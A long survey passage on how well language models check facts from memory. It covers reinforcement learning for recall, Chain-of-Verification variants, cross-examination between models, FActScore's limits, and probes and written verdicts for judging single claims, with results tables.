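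The most relevant result for recall from memory comes from a closed-book experiment on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine several facts. The model received only the question and wrote its own triples, which an answering model then used. The score rose from 24.2% before training to 30.0% after the first stage and 30.1% after the second. Practically all of the gain came from learning to write useful triples.

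It is harder to tell whether those triples are recalled facts. The reward does not prevent a triple from containing the answer, in which case the second model only has to copy it. To trace where the triples came from, Ying and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each one followed from the retrieved facts. They attributed the rest, over 80%, to the model's stored knowledge, but some of those triples may be made up. The share was 95% for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 80% for the much larger Qwen3-8B. Since a larger model would be expected to know more, the share probably does not measure how much the models know.

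In another check, the researchers hid the last item of factually correct triples. The trained 7B model restored it 35.2% of the time, while untrained models, including one with 72B parameters, stayed below 27%. However, the trained model had written those triples itself, and this gave it an advantage.

### Training for longer answers

Drafts that need checking usually contain many facts, and reinforcement learning on short questions does not teach a model which facts to include. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that existing reasoning models made more errors in long answers than comparable non-reasoning models. On average, web search evidence supported 44.7% of the claims in DeepSeek-R1's answers, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

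They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a chain of thought and then a detailed answer. During training, an automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence, but the model itself had no access to search. If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that the evidence supports, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first term rewards precision, the share of claims that are correct. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, with *W* equal to 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 if not. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

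Each term guards against a way of earning reward without giving a better answer. A model can raise its precision by stating only one safe fact, so the second term rewards additional correct facts. But the model can then add irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave correct facts about immigration law. The comparison with the original model's answer discourages adding irrelevant facts like these.

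The researchers trained the model with different weights. The table gives averages over six tests, and the last column shows how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
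| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail, as their main model. Its answers still contain more correct facts than the original model's. One reason may be that they added 1 to the denominator of the precision term to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with a single correct claim therefore scores only 1/2, while one with ten correct claims scores 10/11. This discourages very short answers, and the relevance term also penalizes answers with too little detail to be useful.

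Most of the improvement in precision comes from leaving out errors. The average answer lost about 11 unsupported claims and gained 5.5 supported ones. In its answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model dropped a wrong founder and a made-up number of emergency visits, and added the street address. The added facts suggest better recall, but the omissions reflect better judgment about what to leave out. The study used only automatic evaluation, with no human checks of the results.

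### Better access, new facts or better guesses

A higher score after training could mean that the model recalls stored facts more easily, has learned new ones, or guesses better.

Learning new facts explains little of the gain in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Their training never shows the model a reference answer and can only reinforce answers the model produces itself. A lucky guess on a training question could still teach the model that fact, so the researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question (about 5% of the TriviaQA test and 9% of Natural Questions) and reported gains on the rest. Ma and Hewitt do not report such a filter, so overlapping facts may account for part of their larger gain on TriviaQA.

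To check whether the model could already produce the correct answers, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. When the model's most probable answer had been wrong but 9 to 16 of the samples were correct, training fixed about 52% of the errors. When none of the samples were correct, it still fixed 6–13%. Many of these newly correct answers may have been too rare to appear in 128 samples.

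Pass@k results are similar. On Natural Questions, the trained models did about as well in one or two attempts as the original models in 16 or 32, but the difference had narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. Training therefore mostly makes the model reliably give answers that it already gave occasionally. In *Thinking to Recall*, by contrast, the gap between having reasoning on and off often grew with more attempts. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that reasoning can help models produce some answers that remain rare after this kind of training.

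Better guessing could still explain these gains. An educated guess can also go from an occasional answer to the usual one, for instance if the model learns what sort of answer trivia questions tend to have. The rewards encourage guessing too, because a wrong answer earns no less than a refusal. A model that had been declining to answer some questions would therefore gain by always naming its best candidate, much as Llama did when Tao and colleagues blocked the reply "unsure". The gains carried over between Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which differ in subject and style, so the models cannot have learned only the habits of one test. But a general willingness to guess would carry over as well. Guessing matters more for checking claims than the average score suggests, because a confident wrong answer can make a true claim look false.

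Training works best on questions whose answers the model can barely recall. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of easy, intermediate and very hard questions. Training on the very hard ones, which the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts, produced 83% of the gain from the full training set. The intermediate ones produced 70% and the easy ones 31%. Over many rounds of training, the model occasionally answered a hard question correctly, and the reward made it more likely to give that answer again. On SimpleQA, where the three models started at around 4% or 5%, correct answers were apparently too rare for this to work. Llama and Qwen scored slightly lower after training, and OLMo gained less than a point.

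## Checking a draft with separate questions

A user who wants a biography or a list can't ask about each fact beforehand, because the facts it will contain aren't known until the model writes a draft. Someone can then turn each claim in the draft into a separate question. If the model recalls a fact more reliably when asked about it alone, its answers can expose errors in the draft without a search.

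In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a procedure, CoVe for short. One model carries out all four steps from memory:

1. It drafts an answer.
2. It reads the request and the draft, and writes verification questions that test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers the questions.
4. It revises the draft in light of the answers.

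In the main example, a user asks for politicians born in New York. The model's draft starts with Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When verification questions ask where each was born, the model answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. Its revised list keeps Trump and drops the other two. The model had therefore stored Clinton's birthplace but listed her anyway, perhaps because her name often appears near "New York" for other reasons.

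### What each prompt can see

Models tend to repeat what is in their context. If the context includes the draft when the model answers a verification question, the model can repeat a false claim instead of checking it. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four variants that differ in what the context includes at each step. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for *n* questions, calculated from their description.

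| Variant | In view when the model answers a question | Where it compares answers with the draft | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | the draft, the other questions and earlier answers | in the revision | 3 |
| Two-step | the other questions and earlier answers | in the revision | 4 |
| Factored | only that question | in the revision | *n* + 3 |
| Factor and revise | only that question | in a separate prompt for each question | 2*n* + 3 |

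In the joint variant, the model writes each question and its answer in one run, below the draft. The two-step variant hides the draft, but one answer can still influence the next. The factored variant removes that influence too by putting each question in its own prompt.

In the factored variant, the revision prompt shows the draft and presents the new answers as coming "from another source". The model has to write a version that agrees with both. Factor and revise adds a cross-check before the revision. For each question, a separate prompt shows the original claim and the new answer, and the model labels the claim consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent.

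A cross-check is only useful if the question tests the claim. In one example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft mentions the United States' annexation of Texas in 1845, and the verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico. They say the cross-check should flag the answer, 1836, as an inconsistency. But both dates are right because they belong to different events, so a revision based on this flag would remove a true statement.

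The word "factored" comes from Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), who used separate prompts to answer questions rather than to check drafts. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a model related to Claude 1.3 split each question into subquestions, answered each in a separate prompt, and combined the answers. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, this method was 81.8% accurate, compared with 86.0% for chain of thought and 85.6% when the model answered the subquestions in one continuous text. But when the researchers added misleading cues to the context, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with separate prompts, compared with 11.3 for chain of thought and 16.0 for the continuous text.

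Isolation therefore removes useful context along with misleading context. It is probably better suited to checking a draft than to answering a question, because when checking, the context it removes is the draft itself, which may be wrong.

### Shorter lists with fewer errors

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 65B, a model from 2023, so the scores are now of historical interest. One test had 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", and they graded the answers against Wikidata, a public database of facts. A harder test had 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as endemic orchids of Vietnam. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct.

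| Method | Wikidata precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Category precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Precision on Wikidata doubled, but mainly because the lists became shorter. The two-step variant cut the average list from about 3.5 names to one, removing 77% of the wrong names and 36% of the right ones. Deleting names at random would have left precision at 0.17, so the questions did help to pick out errors. But the revised lists would have been of little use to someone who wanted a list of politicians. They averaged 0.38 right names, so at least 62% of them contained no right name.

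Hiding the draft helped on both tests. It is unclear whether using separate prompts helps further, since the two-step variant did better on one test and the factored variant on the other. On Wikidata, both variants kept about 21 correct names across all 56 lists, and their totals of incorrect names differed by only about six.

A third test suggests that the method can also add correct answers. MultiSpanQA consists of questions with several answers, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked the model 418 of them closed-book. Factored checking raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, from 0.38 to 0.46. F1, which combines the two, rose from 0.39 to 0.48. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the revised answers must have included correct items that the drafts lacked.

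### Why 17% and 70% are not comparable

Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only about 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were right, whereas the model correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names. The two figures measure different things, so the difference between them is not a fourfold gain in accuracy on the same facts.

The 17% is the share of listed people who were born in the city, while the 70% is the share whose birthplace the model named correctly, wherever they were born. Listing Clinton therefore lowers the first figure, but answering "Chicago" when asked for her birthplace raises the second. A model that listed only people born elsewhere but named each birthplace correctly would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

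The verification question also reverses the original request, giving a person and asking for the city instead of giving a city and asking for people. Biographies usually name the person first, so the verification question is probably closer to how the model learned the fact. Part of the benefit may come from avoiding the reversal curse rather than from asking about one fact at a time.

Suppose a draft contains 100 names, 17 of them right, and the model answers 70% of the birthplace questions correctly for both right and wrong names. It confirms about 12 of the right names and wrongly rejects up to five. It gives the true birthplace for about 58 of the 83 wrong names, which shows that they don't belong on the list. It gives a wrong birthplace for the other 25, and each of these names stays on the revised list only if the wrong answer happens to be the city in the request.

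If those 25 answers never named the requested city, the revised list would contain only right names. If they all named it, the list would contain 12 right names and 25 wrong ones, a precision of 0.32, which is what factored checking achieved. The revision step may also have kept some names that the answers had shown to be wrong. But the match suggests that when Llama 65B gave a wrong birthplace, it often repeated the error that had put the name in the draft. Hiding the draft can't correct that error if it is stored in the model's weights.

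A checker's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. A checker that rejected every name in these drafts would be right 83% of the time. *The Future of Facts* (2026) counts a checker as useful only if it beats the accuracy of accepting every answer. If 10% of the candidate answers are false, the checker has to be more than 90% accurate. When a model checks its own answers, the share of false candidates is the model's own error rate. The 70% figure avoids this problem in one respect, since a model can't name a birthplace correctly by always rejecting.

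### FActScore and the biographies

Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested CoVe on biographies, which they graded with a measure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. The scorer splits a text into atomic claims, which Min and colleagues call atomic facts, and checks each against a chosen source, usually Wikipedia. For a text *y*,

f(y) = (atomic facts in *y* that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in *y*)

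FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the prompts that the model answers. If a biography has ten atomic facts and Wikipedia supports seven, it scores 70%. If the model deletes two of the unsupported facts, the score rises to 7/8, or 87.5%, although the reader has learned nothing new. Min and colleagues point out that their score measures only precision.

The next table shows the scores for Llama 65B. The last two columns are the average score multiplied by the average number of facts, so they are approximate.

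| Method | FActScore (%) | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor and revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The improvement again came mostly from deleting facts, but this method deleted more selectively. With the cross-check, biographies lost an average of almost four unsupported facts but only about half a supported fact. The cross-check accounts for 7.7 of the 15.5 points gained. It also kept more supported facts than plain factored checking did. One likely reason is that, without the cross-check, the model has to compare many answers with the draft while rewriting it, all in a single prompt, and discards some facts that the answers confirmed.

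Shortening alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When Dhuliawala and colleagues cut biographies written by another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences, the score rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

They also report that Llama 65B with CoVe outscored PerplexityAI, a system with web search, by 71.4% to 61.6%. That comparison depends on the automatic scorer. Min and colleagues' human annotators gave PerplexityAI 71.5%, about ten points above its automatic score, while their score for ChatGPT was close to the automatic one. On the rarest subjects, PerplexityAI did better than Llama with CoVe even by the automatic score.

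The automatic scorer makes many more mistakes on individual facts than its averages suggest. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that it agreed on only 70% of 786 facts with people who could search the whole internet. The paper attributes this mainly to the limited information the scorer uses. The scorer counts a true statement as an error if its source doesn't include it, so a model can raise its score by deleting true but poorly documented facts.

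Scores of this kind also give credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the request. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every training method that produced long answers. The problem affects methods that encourage models to add facts more than it affects CoVe, which mostly removes them. It is relevant to Chen and colleagues' training because the reward counts supported claims. When Amatya and colleagues repeated that training with a tenth of the original steps, precision on biographies rose by only about one point. This result doesn't confirm the published gains, but the run was too short to refute them.

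### Open questions and yes-or-no questions

A checker can ask "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" or "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Haçienda?" The second question repeats the draft's false claim, so the model can agree without recalling anything, whereas the first requires it to name a club.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the two kinds of question on the Wikipedia category lists. They also used a fixed template to ask whether each name answered the original question. The table gives the precision of the revised lists.

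| Verification questions | Joint | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed yes-or-no template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes-or-no questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open questions written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions did better only in the factored variant. That makes sense, because in the joint variant the draft is already in the context, so leaving the claim out of the question doesn't hide it. But the difference between 0.22 and 0.19 amounts to only three or four names across the whole test, since the revised lists contained only about two names each.

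ChatGPT can agree with a false claim in a question even when it has stored the fact that refutes it. When asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, it correctly answered July 29, 1957, but when asked whether he was born on July 27, 1957, it said yes. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then added that he was born at a hospital in Washington, D.C.

### Why plain chain of thought made the lists worse

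Dhuliawala and colleagues also tried "Let's think step by step" on Llama 2 70B Chat, and its precision on the Wikidata lists fell from 0.12 to 0.08. The number of correct names per list rose from 0.55 to 0.75, but the number of wrong names more than doubled, from 3.93 to 8.92. The model may have recalled more of the right people, but the prompt included no instruction to check each name before listing it.

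The scoring may have exaggerated the drop. The chat model tended to add extra text, so the researchers used a separate program to extract the names from its output. If the program also extracted names that the model mentioned while reasoning, some of the names counted as wrong answers were never given as answers.

This result doesn't directly compare chain of thought with CoVe, since the chain-of-thought score comes from Llama 2 70B Chat and the CoVe score from Llama 65B. But it shows why extra recall isn't enough for a list. When a question has one answer, the model must choose among the candidates it recalls, whereas in an open-ended list it can include them all.

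### Cross-examination

A related method looks for contradictions. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an examiner model questions the model that made a claim. The same model can play both roles under different prompts. In the paper's example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The other model answers that the god is Hymenaeus and that Hera is a goddess of marriage. After a follow-up question about Hymenaeus, the examiner rejects the claim.

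Unlike CoVe, this method gives a verdict and doesn't rewrite anything. The examiner can also base its next question on the previous answers. But this isn't factored checking, because the examined model still has the claim in its context when it answers. Its prompt asks it to answer questions "regarding your claim".

The researchers tested ChatGPT as its own examiner on four closed-book question sets. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 18–36% of its false claims. A majority vote over three cross-examinations caught 76–84% of them, and 82–87% of the claims it rejected were false. The method also rejects a claim when the examiner reaches no clear verdict, which happened in 9–15% of examinations. This catches more false claims but also rejects some true ones.

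Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the success, but their figures for GPT-3 don't clearly support this. On Natural Questions, F1 was 78.0 with follow-ups and a vote over three examinations, 68.5 with follow-ups and a single examination, and 68.3 without follow-ups. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, nearly all of the difference between 78.0 and 68.3 came from the vote.

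Cross-examination fails when the model's errors are consistent with each other. For instance, ChatGPT or GPT-3 might claim that an octahedron has eight corners. Asked how many it has, the model again answers eight and adds that three edges meet at each. This describes a cube (an octahedron has six corners), but the examiner finds no contradiction between the statements. In a manual review of 96 examinations, the model had given at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim. Checking for consistency can still reveal facts that the model stores but fails to apply.

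### Results on current models

CoVe has done much less well on 2026 models, at least in chemistry. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tried it on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Neither CoVe nor asking a model to critique its own answer gave a real improvement on any kind of claim they tested, including molecular formulas and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements).

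Some of the models had few errors to correct. GPT-5.5 got about 1% of its formulas wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 about 10%, compared with 46% for Qwen3-235B. The models also seem to have been able to revise their answers, since they corrected an error in 80–97% of cases when Polat and colleagues flagged it and supplied the right value from a database. Their own verification answers evidently didn't supply the right values. Errors were most common for recently discovered compounds, whose formulas the models may never have stored.

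The form of the task may matter too. Verification questions about a list of politicians are easier than the original request, but the obvious verification question about a molecular formula nearly repeats the original question. Splitting up a draft can't help much when its only claim is the one the user asked about. These results are therefore weaker evidence about biographies, where the model chooses many facts itself.

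### Training a model to question its answers

Developers can also train a model to do this checking itself. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) built training examples in which a model answers a trivia question, answers a related verification question without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. A judge model checks whether the first and last answers agree. The example ends with an answer if they agree and a refusal if they don't.

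Such examples contain false answers, which the model could learn as facts. The researchers therefore left the false parts in the text but excluded them from the training objective. In the version shown below, they excluded everything up to and including the last false answer. The figures are percentages of all TriviaQA questions, and the rest are refusals.

| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
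|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0 → 74.7 | 22.0 → 10.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8 → 70.9 | 23.1 → 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 → 61.1 | 32.2 → 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9 → 75.8 | 14.8 → 9.7 |

As with the lists, the models became more reliable mostly by giving fewer answers. They also lost right answers, at rates that varied widely. Gemma-2-9B lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided, while Llama lost almost as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones.

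The benefit carried over to questions from other sources. On Natural Questions, the share of Gemma-2-9B's answers that were correct rose from 53.5% to 62.2%. Sampling several answers and refusing when they disagreed did about as well (62.3%) without any training, but it kept fewer of the model's originally correct answers (84.8%, against 88.8%).

The trained model writes its first answer, the verification question and everything else in one run. This takes fewer prompts, but the model can see its first answer when it answers the verification question, as in the joint variant of CoVe. Altinisik and colleagues generated the training examples with that answer hidden, which may teach the model to rely on it less. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes an Arabic system whose training used the same kind of example.

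### What the checks cost

Dhuliawala and colleagues don't report how many tokens CoVe uses, but the number of prompts gives some idea. With factor and revise, a biography with 17 claims and one question for each would need at least 37 prompts (2 × 17 + 3). The real number was higher, because the researchers planned the questions sentence by sentence. Each prompt also contained worked examples, which added tokens. Questions about different claims can run at the same time, so the user waits for about five rounds rather than 37.

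Cross-examination took six or seven questions per claim on average, and taking a vote over three examinations raises that to about 20. Polat and colleagues found that choosing the best of eight sampled answers took about eight times as many calls as answering once. Their database checker took about 1.75 times as many, because they requested a new answer only when a check failed.

Dollar figures for current models are harder to find. In one study of a different task, *On the Limitations of Large Language Models for Conceptual Database Modeling* (2026), adding a verifier and a revision to GPT-5.1's chain of thought raised the average cost from $0.089 to $0.235 but did little to improve the result.

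## Judging a single claim from memory

To answer a verification question, a model has to produce a fact, which is then compared with the draft. A checker can also show the model the claim itself and ask whether it is true. The model then has to recognize a fact rather than recall it.

### From a claim to a score

The simplest way to check a claim such as "Oasis played their first gig at the Haçienda" is to prompt the model for one word, true or false. That word doesn't show the model's confidence, so a claim it narrowly classifies as true gets the same answer as one it classifies as true with high confidence.

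A finer score uses the probabilities that the network gives to "true" and "false" as the next token:

s = p(true) / (p(true) + p(false))

If "true" has a probability of 0.30 and "false" 0.50, the claim scores 0.375. Kadavath and colleagues popularized this kind of score in 2022 as a way for models to assess their own answers. According to a summary by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, the models in that study assessed themselves poorly at first, but much better when the prompt included up to 20 solved examples.

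Sequence probability scores a claim by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without asking the model for a judgment. It assumes that a model assigns higher probability to true sentences than to false ones. It takes little compute, but a long sentence or a rare name lowers the score even when the claim is true. Perplexity corrects for length but not for rare names or odd wording.

A model can also write out some reasoning before giving its verdict. Vazhentsev and colleagues use a prompt with ten solved examples and a few rules, one of which is that a small error in a date makes a claim false. The model writes a one- or two-sentence explanation, then TRUE or FALSE.

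Finally, a probe can estimate the truth of a claim from the network's activations. Vazhentsev and colleagues built one called INTRA, which works in three steps:

1. In each of the network's middle layers *l*, it combines the activations h of all the claim's tokens into one weighted average, h_l(claim). The weights come from training, so some tokens count for more than others.
2. A linear classifier turns that average into a probability that the claim is true, p_l = σ(W · h_l(claim)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
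3. A second small model combines the layers. It puts their probabilities on a common scale, q(p_l), and adds them up with learned weights: score = Σ β_l · q(p_l) + b.

Combining layers matters because the best layer varies with the kind of claim. For Llama 3.1 8B, layers 11 to 22 together gave an average score of 77.7 on the measure explained below, while layer 16 alone gave 74.4 and the first nine layers gave 65.3.

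### Why recognizing is easier than recalling

A true claim already contains the answer, so the model only has to recognize it.

WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions show how much this can help. Each offers the right answer and three wrong ones of the same type and on a similar theme. Models struggle to answer reverse questions unaided. Here, those questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues point to a similar effect in people, the "feeling of knowing", in which someone can't recall an answer but correctly predicts that they would recognize it.

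The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the two versions offer different options. Three wrong bands may be easier to rule out than three wrong bassists. Still, the results suggest that a checker can use some facts that the model would fail to produce.

Judging a single claim is harder than choosing among options. In a four-option question, the model only has to rate the right answer above the other three. A single claim comes with nothing to compare it to, so its score must be high or low enough by itself to settle whether the claim is true.

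Suppose a model gives these invented scores to four claims about where two bands first played:

| Band | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Famous band | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Obscure band | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the model has to choose between the two venues for each band, it is right both times. But no single cut-off separates the true claims from the false ones, because the false claim about the famous band scores higher than the true claim about the obscure one. A cut-off of 0.55, for example, accepts that false claim and rejects that true one.

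The usual measure for such scores is ROC-AUC, the probability that a checker ranks a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one. Here the checker does so in three of the four possible pairs, so its ROC-AUC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%. ROC-AUC resembles the measure K in *Inside-Out*, but it also compares claims about different subjects, not just answers to the same question.

A model judging a single claim also lacks the hint that multiple-choice options can give about whether its answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that some models stated 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was missing, they picked the closest option and stated 85%.

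### What small models can judge without a search

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested 18 methods on nine sets of claims, using three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). They also ran the much larger GPT-4.1 for comparison. The table shows averages over the nine sets and the three small models. PR-AUC, a second measure, reflects how often the claims a checker flags are really false. The times are per claim, measured with Ministral.

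| Method | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Milliseconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 68.8 | 64.9 | 30 |
| Verdict after a short explanation | 72.0 | 66.5 | 250 |
| INTRA probe | 73.3 | 69.0 | 56 |
| Verdict with search results | 77.5 | 68.9 | 950 |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 84.0 | 78.3 | – |

The PR-AUC of 66.5 for the verdict after an explanation corrects the published average of 64.5. The figures for the three models are 68.4, 66.5 and 64.5, which average 66.5. The correction affects the ranking, because the published average would put this method below sequence probability.

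All the small-model methods are well above chance but far from reliable. GPT-4.1 without search beat the small models with search, which fits the finding that larger models store more facts.

The averages conceal large differences between kinds of claim. These are the ROC-AUC scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4.1 in the last column:

| Claims | Sequence probability | Verdict after explanation | INTRA | Verdict with search | GPT-4.1 |
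|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA: answers to simple questions | 78.2 | 72.8 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 84.7 |
| AVeriTeC: real claims, checked by people | 67.4 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| UHead: long answers on popular subjects | 69.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 72.7 | 87.0 |
| Cities: which country a city is in | 95.8 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Common Claims: statements written by GPT-3 | 65.0 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 80.3 |
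| Companies: facts about well-known firms | 74.9 | 89.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 92.3 |
| CounterFact: facts with one detail changed | 70.1 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 90.8 |
| WildHallucinations: long answers on obscure subjects | 70.0 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 |
| X-Fact: claims in 25 languages | 53.5 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 73.3 | 62.8 |

Search raised Llama's score by three points on average, but the whole gain came from AVeriTeC and X-Fact. Both consist of claims that people had already fact-checked, so the search may sometimes have found the published verdict. On the other seven sets, search made no difference or lowered the score slightly. For simple encyclopedic claims, five search snippets did not help Llama judge any better than it could from memory.

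INTRA's average lead over Llama's stated verdicts is 3.0 points, but only 1.3 without PopQA. The researchers trained INTRA on PopQA claims, and its largest advantage is on the PopQA test set, although they kept the training subjects and question templates out of that set. With Phi-4-mini, two simpler probes beat INTRA by more than three points. A probe can match a written verdict in about a quarter of the running time, but the best probe depends on the model.

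When the researchers divided PopQA by the popularity of its subjects, the written verdict had its biggest advantage in the least popular group, and the advantage shrank as popularity rose. Sequence probability showed the reverse pattern and failed on the rarest subjects. Reasoning also recovers the most facts where recall is weakest, so the explanation may have helped the model with rare subjects. But sequence probability is also at a disadvantage with these subjects, because an unusual name lowers the probability of any sentence that contains it.

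The models had the most trouble with languages other than English, where they refused to judge, or did something similar, in up to 58% of cases. This probably explains much of Llama's score of 51.9 on X-Fact, which is close to chance. A system that treats a refusal as a verdict of "false" will reject true claims because of the language they are in.

Two features of the test limit how far these results apply to real drafts. First, the researchers removed claims that made no sense without their context, such as "He rose to international fame", which cut the UHead set by more than half. Someone checking a real draft would have to rewrite such sentences before judging them. Second, automatic methods decided which claims in PopQA and WildHallucinations were true, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

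### Does reasoning improve the verdict?

Vazhentsev and colleagues' results don't show whether explaining first makes a verdict more accurate, because every written verdict in their test follows an explanation. Comparing the written verdicts with sequence probability doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the written verdicts also benefit from instructions and ten examples.

Researchers tried to improve verdicts with reasoning before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Zhang and Gao proposed hierarchical step-by-step prompting (HiSS) for news claims. The model splits a claim into smaller ones, then generates and answers questions about each before giving an overall verdict. HiSS searches the web when the model is not confident of an answer, so its results don't show how well the model could judge claims from memory alone.

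A larger and more recent comparison found only small and inconsistent gains from reasoning. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning and standard models about 6,100 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models saw only the claim and who had made it, and chose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or "Not Enough Information". The score was macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels. Without search, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Where reasoning models did better, the average gain was 0.06, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than its standard counterpart.

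This is weak evidence against reasoning. The models in each pair may differ in more than their reasoning training. For instance, the researchers compared both o1 and o3-mini with GPT-4o. The prompt also asked every model to justify its label, so even the standard models wrote some explanation.

To choose between "Mostly True" and "Half True", a model also has to judge how PolitiFact would weigh missing context, which it can't do just by recalling facts about the subject. An earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite found that GPT-3 correctly classified nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it only had to choose between true and false.

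When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the supplied summaries nearly always included the one for the matching article. The high score therefore mostly shows that models can find and copy a verdict.

Studies that turn reasoning on and off in the same model come closer to a controlled test, but they measure tasks related to claim checking rather than claim checking itself. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares the two modes of Qwen3 models on TriviaQA. With reasoning on, the models correctly answered some questions they had missed with it off, but missed some they had answered correctly. Reasoning could cause similar errors in claim checking if an invented detail made a true claim look false.

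*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B evaluate sources. With reasoning off, the models treated sources with specious numbers about the same as sources with plausible ones. Turning reasoning on did not correct this in any of the four. The task required noticing a specious number rather than recalling a fact, and reasoning doesn't help with that if the model never considers whether the number is plausible.

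None of these studies compares one model's closed-book verdicts on the same true and false claims with and without reasoning. Such a test should report true and false claims separately, because reasoning may affect them differently. The model can often recognize the answer in a true claim immediately, so reasoning has less to add. If the claim is false, reasoning could bring up the right answer, such as the Boardwalk, and show that the claim doesn't match it.

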